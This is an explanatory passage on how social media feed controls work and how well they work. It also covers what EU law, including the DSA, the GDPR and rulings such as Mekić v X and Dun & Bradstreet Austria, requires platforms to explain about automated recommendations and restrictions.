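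Meta's list probably summarizes the model's profile of a user and sends the user's edits back to the model. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals. A few topic names can't contain everything in those signals. A topic that Maya doesn't edit might only describe what the model was already doing, without affecting it.

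Meta has disclosed a little about how it combines the two. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, when a user adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period. Adding an interest is therefore more like a trial than a permanent setting.

Facebook's earlier "Show more" and "Show less" buttons are an example of how a platform can turn a user's instruction into a prediction. Meta (2022) explained that people press such buttons far less often than they like posts, so the company had to train a model to predict their preferences from fewer examples and then connect it to the existing system. When Maya pressed "Show less", she gave that model an example to learn from, and the system weighed the model's estimate against its others.

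### Fixed topics and written requests

TikTok's "Manage Topics" page has sliders for broad subjects such as travel and sports. Everyone gets the same subjects, so users learn little from the page about what TikTok has inferred from their viewing. Trattner points out that, according to TikTok, turning a subject down doesn't remove it entirely. TikTok also offers keyword filters. The European Commission has preliminarily found that viewing time can outweigh an explicit request, which suggests that TikTok, like Meta, treats at least some instructions as one signal among many.

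Other controls let users make requests in their own words. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users can make a request to the algorithm in a public post that begins "Dear Algo", and it lasts three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out that Meta did not disclose how it weighs these requests against other signals or how it handles conflicting requests.

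YouTube announced Custom Feeds in September 2026. A user describes a feed, such as "evening wind down with long documentaries", and a language model creates it beside the usual recommendations (Yildirim, 2026, *YouTube Will Now Let You Customize Your Algorithm Using AI*). Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product* describes Attie, a Bluesky assistant that uses a coding agent to build a feed from the user's description.

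These descriptions record what a user wants, not what the platform has inferred. YouTube's suggestions come closer to revealing an inference. It offered Yildirim a "cozy pop girl feed" and "AI policy breakdowns under 15 mins", but didn't say what had prompted either. A separate feed does let Maya compare it with the ordinary one and see what her description changed.

### MySky's visible pipeline

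MySky lets users change the actual settings of a ranking system. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built it as a feed on Bluesky. By late August 2026 it had more than 60,000 daily users, according to Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*. Its control panel follows the order in which the system works, and DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show it with these values:

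| Stage | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Time window | 7 days |
| Sources | Accounts the user follows | 30% |
| Sources | Posts that those accounts liked | 20% |
| Sources | Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| Sources | Popular posts | 25% |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Constructive | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Politics | 1.0 |
| Diversity | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics | A button for each |

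The four source percentages add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others. A post's constructiveness score rises with qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and respect, and falls with scapegoating and toxicity. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that an angry post can still score well if its anger helps people relate across a difference.

The two main ranking sliders set how much weight engagement and constructiveness get. Suppose one post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.3 for constructiveness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the system adds the weighted scores, equal weights put the second post ahead, 0.60 to 0.55. If Maya moves engagement to 0.7 and constructiveness to 0.3, the first post leads, 0.65 to 0.56. The order changes when engagement has more than about 57% of the weight.

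According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, the slider panel shows the whole pipeline "exactly as it runs" rather than a translation of it, and outsiders can inspect the code. A second panel, "Why Am I Seeing This?", shows where a post came from and how each component affected its position. X doesn't give Maya this kind of breakdown for post B.

But the sliders control how MySky uses its predictions, not what it infers about Maya. A model with two networks, similar to the one in X's candidate search, estimates how likely she is to like or reply to a post. She can lower the weight on that estimate, but she can't open her embedding and correct the inference that she enjoys axe videos. Stray plans to add a language model that scores each post against a description in the user's own words. Maya's description would then be a direct input to the score, alongside the predictions she can't read.

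### Ranking from a profile in plain language

Some research systems let users edit the inference itself. *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) describes an early one. The system represents a person's tastes as preferences for sets of items. It can state these preferences in sentences, and it bases its recommendations on them. In a standard test on past ratings, it performed about as well as traditional rating-based methods. It also let users improve their recommendations with a few corrections, whereas changing an ordinary profile can mean revising many old ratings.

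Language models have since made freer descriptions possible. *TEARS* (Penaloza, Gouvert and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a short summary of a user's tastes from the items the user rated. One network turns the summary into an embedding, and another does the same with the ratings. Training aligns the two embeddings, and the system recommends items based on a mixture of them. A setting determines how much of the mixture comes from the summary.

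That setting determines how scrutable the profile is. If only the text counts, the summary contains everything the recommender uses about the user. If the ratings count too, deleting "crime dramas" from the summary leaves the evidence for them in the ratings. Suppose, after the edit, the text alone would give a crime drama a score of 0.1 and the ratings alone would give it 0.7. A simple average would be 0.4, which could still be high enough for the system to recommend it.

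The hybrid version of TEARS gives users more control and could also make more accurate recommendations than three popular recommenders that learn only from ratings. Adding a readable summary therefore need not make recommendations worse, though this doesn't show that the summary could replace the ratings without losing accuracy. The researchers tested control with simulated edits. This measured whether the recommendations move in the requested direction, but not whether real people would know what to write.

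Text alone works best when a system knows little about someone. Sanner, Balog and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders for Language- and Item-based Preferences* (2023) that language models given only people's written preferences could compete with standard methods given a few rated items. A new user can describe in one sentence a taste that would otherwise take many clicks to reveal.

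These results don't show how much accuracy a platform such as Instagram would lose by using text-only profiles. A paragraph would leave out most of a history of several thousand videos, so the profile would probably be less accurate for heavy users. A model would still have to interpret the text, and its reading of "light comedy" might differ from Maya's.

### Do the controls work?

The best-known early test, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos on YouTube. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing in the control group. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

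| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted videos that YouTube recommended to the control group, it would recommend about 89 to people whose button sent "Not interested". The control group matters because some subjects would have faded from people's feeds anyway.

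Liu, Wu and Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). Their automated accounts watched many videos on one subject and then repeatedly used one method to get rid of it. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the homepage recommendations on that subject. It had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

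The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Recommendations are easy to correct for an automated account with a short history and one planted interest, especially if it keeps pressing the button. Mozilla's volunteers had real histories, in which hundreds of other actions could support similar recommendations. The 88% figure is therefore better evidence that the button has an effect than of how much change a typical user will notice.

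Kaplan and colleagues' study of TikTok and Castleman and Korolova's study of Facebook ads also found little lasting effect. None of these studies covers Your Algorithm, which lets users give more specific instructions than a single button does and might work better.

Trattner proposes testing such controls over time. Researchers would check whether an excluded topic returns too soon, whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than in a suitable baseline, and whether people understand the resulting feed. A single-session test could miss that a control's effect disappears within a week.

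### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. The reader can now tell the platform to stop recommending the subject. If they later open one article about it, the platform has to decide whether to give more weight to the request or the click.

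The answer depends on whether the system treats the instruction as evidence or as a rule. Suppose it estimates interest as the share of videos the reader finishes, and the reader has finished 12 of 15 about the illness, or 80%. If it counts the instruction as ten unfinished videos, the estimate falls to 12 out of 25, or 48%. If the reader then finishes ten more, perhaps because they are frightening, it rises to 22 out of 35, or 63%. The instruction carries less weight with each new video. Under a rule, the system would recommend no videos about the illness until the rule expired, whatever the estimate.

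Trattner wants an explicit removal or pause to work like the rule, lasting for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article should not end it. Later behaviour can still modify softer requests such as "show less" if the platform makes that clear. Meta's *User Control* already includes a simple control of the firmer kind, a snooze that lasts 30 days. Hiding a post, by contrast, only helps train the system to show fewer like it.

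This seems right for removals, because a user who removes a subject may be trying to stop watching it. Overriding the removal because they watched it again would defeat its purpose. But if Maya adds "pottery" and then skips every pottery video, it is reasonable for the extra weight to run out, since she has tried the subject and can add it again.

A firm rule can still go wrong if the platform misunderstands its scope. Someone who pauses videos about cancer may still want to see a friend's post about chemotherapy. Trattner proposes that the platform leave followed accounts and search unaffected, and explain how it interpreted the request so that the user can correct it. "I will stop recommending videos about cancer from accounts you don't follow until 5 March" would be a good explanation, because it is specific enough for Maya to notice if the platform breaks it.

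A full reset doesn't solve this problem. Instagram's reset clears the recommendations, but the system then learns from new behaviour and may rebuild the interest the user wanted to lose.

### People who never open the settings

Controls can help only people who find them. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu, Wu and Resnick found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed, even though it is in a menu beside every recommended video. Settings pages are harder to find. MySky's 60,000 daily users chose an unusual feed, so they are probably more interested in controls than most people. Even so, some of them may not move its sliders.

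Users who never open the panel get the default settings. DiResta and Stray acknowledge the power of defaults and argue that no algorithm is free of values. Their own default weights engagement and constructiveness equally, which is a value judgement they make for these users. This improves on an ordinary feed because other people can see the judgement and argue about it.

Instructions from a few users could also improve the feed for others. Using Meta's 2022 approach of predicting preferences from scarce feedback, a platform can learn which posts people tend to reject and show fewer of them by default. Users who never touch a setting would benefit, but from another prediction that they can't inspect. The people who give feedback may also want different things from those who don't.

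Controls can also shift responsibility from the platform to the user. TikTok answered the Commission's accusation about rabbit holes partly by pointing to its controls. Trattner, who supports stronger controls, says they can't replace safe defaults. A person with an eating disorder would have to find the right page, recognise "weight loss" as the problem and turn that topic down while the videos were still hard to resist. If that person doesn't change the setting, the platform has no good reason to treat this as consent.

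## What the law accepts as an explanation

In most of the world, platforms can choose what to tell users about their feeds. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) and its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), impose several duties, which differ in who gets an explanation and what it must contain.

| Duty | When it applies | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
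| Main parameters (DSA, Article 27) | Always | Tell everyone which criteria matter most to its recommendations, and why they carry the importance they do |
| Statement of reasons (DSA, Article 17) | When it restricts content or an account as illegal or against its rules | Tell the person what it restricted, on what facts and under which rule, whether it used automation, and how to appeal |
| Logic of a decision (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | When someone asks about a fully automated decision that significantly affects them | Give meaningful information about the logic, importance and expected consequences |
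| Feed without profiling (DSA, Article 38) | Always, on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling |

Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using personal data, for example to predict their interests or behaviour. X clearly does this when it calculates probabilities for Maya.

A platform can meet the duty to describe its main parameters without telling Maya much about her own feed. A platform with the weights in her example could write, "We put first the posts you are most likely to reply to, like or share. A predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like because we want people to talk to each other." The description must include the reason at the end, so a published list of weights would not be enough. But every user would get the same text, and it would not mention post A or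 post B.

A statement of reasons is much more specific, but an author whose post reached few people because the model expected few replies has no right to one. If a platform reliably sends the statements it owes, an author who hasn't received one can rule out a restriction. It is less clear whether a post has been restricted when a ranking model lowers it partly because of the estimated probability that it is hate speech, but nobody has decided that it breaks a rule. The DSA also exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk from the requirement to send a statement, so platforms don't have to help spammers evade their filters.

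### A refused phone contract

The most detailed ruling on explanations concerns a credit score. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for the reasoning, Dun & Bradstreet supplied a score that indicated very good credit, which did not explain the refusal.

A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's own.

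In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made and of its result, because otherwise they can't effectively contest it. The company must give this explanation even when the calculation is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

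According to the court's English press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. "Actually" means that a plausible explanation is not enough if it doesn't match the procedure used. If the real assessment differed from the one sent to CK, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

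The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 40 and uses this invented formula:

score = 30 + 5 × (years at current address) − 10 × (missed payments)

Someone with three years at the same address and one missed payment scores 35. The lender could write, "We used your address history and payment record. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 45 and we would have accepted you." The applicant could then dispute the missed payment without seeing the formula. Another year at the same address would also have been just enough for acceptance, so the lender should probably mention that.

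Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU found this rule incompatible with the GDPR, which requires a decision in each case.

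This procedure would suit feeds, because a prediction about Maya depends partly on other people's behaviour. She couldn't inspect their records, but a regulator could check the explanation for her.

### When showing a post is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit scores fall under it because they can lead to someone being denied a contract. Metikoš (2023) notes that it is unclear whether the right to information about the logic behind a decision also covers other automated decisions.

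Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in the earlier SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a probability is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A platform both calculates its probabilities and acts on them, so the main question for feeds is whether the effect on the user is significant.

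The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted on 17 September 2026, that "it cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22, notably when this can have serious consequences. Courts don't have to follow this cautious statement. It leaves room for some claims about feeds without treating every ranked post as a decision that the platform must explain.

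The order of posts A and B is very unlikely to qualify. The kind of "rabbit hole" that the Commission accuses TikTok of creating is more likely to qualify. The alleged harm comes from repetition, so a useful explanation would have to cover the pattern. For example, it could tell a user that a third of the videos they were shown last month were about weight loss because they had watched earlier ones to the end.

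Authorities have a practical reason to keep the category small. Article 22 generally prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the platform relies on a contract or consent, the person can also demand that a human intervene. Human review is reasonable for a suspended account, but X could not have staff review the order of every feed.

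### Danny Mekić against X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, used both laws after X secretly restricted his account. In a post on 11 October 2023, he criticised an EU plan to scan private messages for evidence of child abuse. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's automated system flagged it. X then hid his account from search suggestions and hid his posts from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

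Mekić found out from other users. X lifted the restriction on 16 October after a review found it unjustified, but didn't tell him that either. In the case about Article 17 of the DSA, X relied on three messages:

| Date | What X wrote | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2023 | A specialist would review his request | It didn't mention a restriction |
| 14 November 2023 | X's systems look for posts about child abuse and may limit their reach | It was too general, and X couldn't prove that he had received it |
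| 12 January 2024 | His post had triggered a temporary restriction, which X had since lifted | It didn't describe the extent of the restriction or how to challenge it |

The Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on 5 July 2024 that X had broken the DSA. X had argued that sending statements of reasons would be disproportionate, given how many posts it hosts. The court answered that the DSA places heavier duties on large platforms. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes the ruling as, to his knowledge, the first on shadowbanning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the DSA. The claimant, Mekić, had sought $1.87 for the days when he paid for a service he didn't fully receive. X said that this small-claims procedure allows no appeal.

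The Amsterdam District Court (2024) had decided his GDPR request in a separate order a day earlier. X argued that its decision to restrict his account wasn't automated, because people had set the detection system's parameters. The court disagreed, since no person took part in the decision itself. It found the effect significant because Mekić used the account for his work, and because a suspected link to child abuse could have serious consequences, such as preventing him from entering the United States.

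The court ordered X to tell Mekić which factors it had considered, in enough detail for him to understand and contest the decision. X also had to disclose his reputation scores, the labels on his account and his entries in Guano, an internal log of actions taken on each account. He had no right to the algorithm itself. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply, and the district court later upheld penalty payments against it, according to Pinsent Masons.

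X appealed against the GDPR order. It had given Mekić the Guano entries with large parts blacked out, claiming that the full text would reveal trade secrets about moderation, spam filters and advertising. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion for the appeal, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos argued that the entries show the results of moderation rather than its logic.

According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the appeal court read the uncensored entries itself and considered each category separately. It rejected most of X's claims. X couldn't show, for instance, how telling this one user about labels for unsuitable content would help anyone evade its systems. The court did let X withhold employees' names. It also let X give only the day of each automated action rather than the exact time, because bot operators could use exact times to learn how fast X's defences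 respond.

That ruling came on 14 April 2026 and took effect immediately, according to *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* by van Bruggen (2026) of the Dutch justice ministry. There is no public sign so far of a further appeal. Van Bruggen says the ruling applies the existing right of access rather than reinterpreting it, and shows that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

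Mekić's case against X is a strong precedent against vague answers and blanket claims of secrecy. It does little to show whether a probabilistic model can meet the legal standard, because the court found that X's system had selected posts by the words in them. Mekić spent two and a half years disputing a five-day restriction that X could have explained accurately on the first day by writing, "We restricted your account because your post contained this word."

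### What a compliant answer would tell Maya

Suppose a platform demotes posts that its model considers at least 70% likely to be hate speech, and one of Maya's posts gets 71%. A compliant statement of reasons might read:

> On 3 December we reduced the reach of your post about the rail strike throughout the EU for 30 days. Our automated system classified it as hate speech under section 4 of our rules, because it treated your description of the strikers as an insult to their nationality. Nobody had reported the post. You can complain to us here, use an independent dispute body or go to court.

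The statement doesn't give the probability, and Article 17 doesn't expressly require it to. If it included "Our model gave your post 71%", Maya would know that the case was close and perhaps worth appealing, but not why the post breaks the rule. A platform might persuade a court that exact scores would help people evade its model, as X did with exact times.

The sentence about nationality is the hardest for the platform to get right. The statement has to give the facts behind the decision, but a neural network doesn't record that it found an insult. If a moderator or a language model writes the reason afterwards, that reason may justify the restriction well without describing what the network responded to. The platform could check by deleting the phrase and running the network again. If the estimate stayed at 71%, the reason would be false.

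Suppose the order of posts A and B did count as a significant decision, unlikely as that is. X could tell Maya, "We compared these posts using your past likes, replies and shares, and they were almost tied. If you had replied to one more post by A's author last month, A would have come first." This example is invented, and X would have to rerun the model to confirm it. An answer like this follows the CJEU's suggestion without requiring anyone to name the entries of an embedding.

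This approach works less well when one post scores far higher than the others, because the explanation might have to list 20 past actions, as in the deletion experiments, and would not be concise. When two posts are almost tied, many different small changes could each reverse their order, so no single one is *the* reason. A learned model can probably meet the CJEU's standard in some cases if courts accept an explanation of what would have changed the result instead of why the model learned to respond that way. No court has yet decided whether that is sufficient for a feed.

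Maya may also have a simpler right, because the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of their personal data. The Dutch court applied this right to reputation scores and labels that X had produced itself. By the same reasoning, Maya could probably ask for any predicted probabilities that X still holds about her, even if the order of her feed is not a significant decision. X may have none to give her if it deletes them as soon as the feed loads.

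### Keeping a feed without profiling

Users who choose the option in Article 38 don't need a personal explanation. If a platform ranks posts by overall popularity and uses no information about Maya, "many people liked this" can be nearly the whole reason she sees a post. But the DSA doesn't require newest-first order, so a feed under this option could still use a complicated formula.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram made this option hard to find and didn't let users save it permanently. It won in Amsterdam in October 2025. Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, according to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), but also appealed. On 10 March, the appeal court again ruled in favour of Bits of Freedom in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), as the organisation reports in EDRi's *Court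 again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026).

The EDPB's guidelines add that platforms should present both options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. Platforms should also stop collecting and processing data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is active. If Maya used that feed for six months and then switched back, a platform that followed this advice would not have added to its profile of her during that time.

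### Complaints and enforcement

An explanation is of limited use to a user who can't act on it. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed against a moderation decision. Meta promised changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has four months to provide accessible systems for reporting illegal content and handling complaints. These commitments should make it easier for users to respond to a statement of reasons, but they don't ensure that the reasons are true.

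Individuals have had some success in court. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, a court in Ghent found in another shadowbanning case that Meta had broken the GDPR by not disclosing its use of automated decision-making, the logic behind it or the expected consequences.

Regulators don't take up every complaint. The Dutch regulator ACM refused Mekić's request to act against X, and van Bruggen explains that the ACM may consider a pending court case when setting priorities. Few people would sue over a restriction that lasts less than a week, so most faulty explanations will probably go unchallenged unless regulators check them in bulk.

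### Rules in China and the United States

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, combine several of these duties. Platforms must publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their recommendation services. They must also let users turn off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags that describe their personal characteristics. The DSA doesn't require platforms to let users edit such tags. As with Meta's lists, editing them helps only if the ranking model relies on them. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, the platform must give the user an explanation, but the Chinese provisions don't specify what it must contain.

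American credit law specifies more precisely what an explanation must contain. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. This rule doesn't apply to social media and would be hard to adapt to it. A lender can usually choose four reasons from a fixed list of factors, but the four most influential actions in a history of several thousand may account for very little of what Maya sees.
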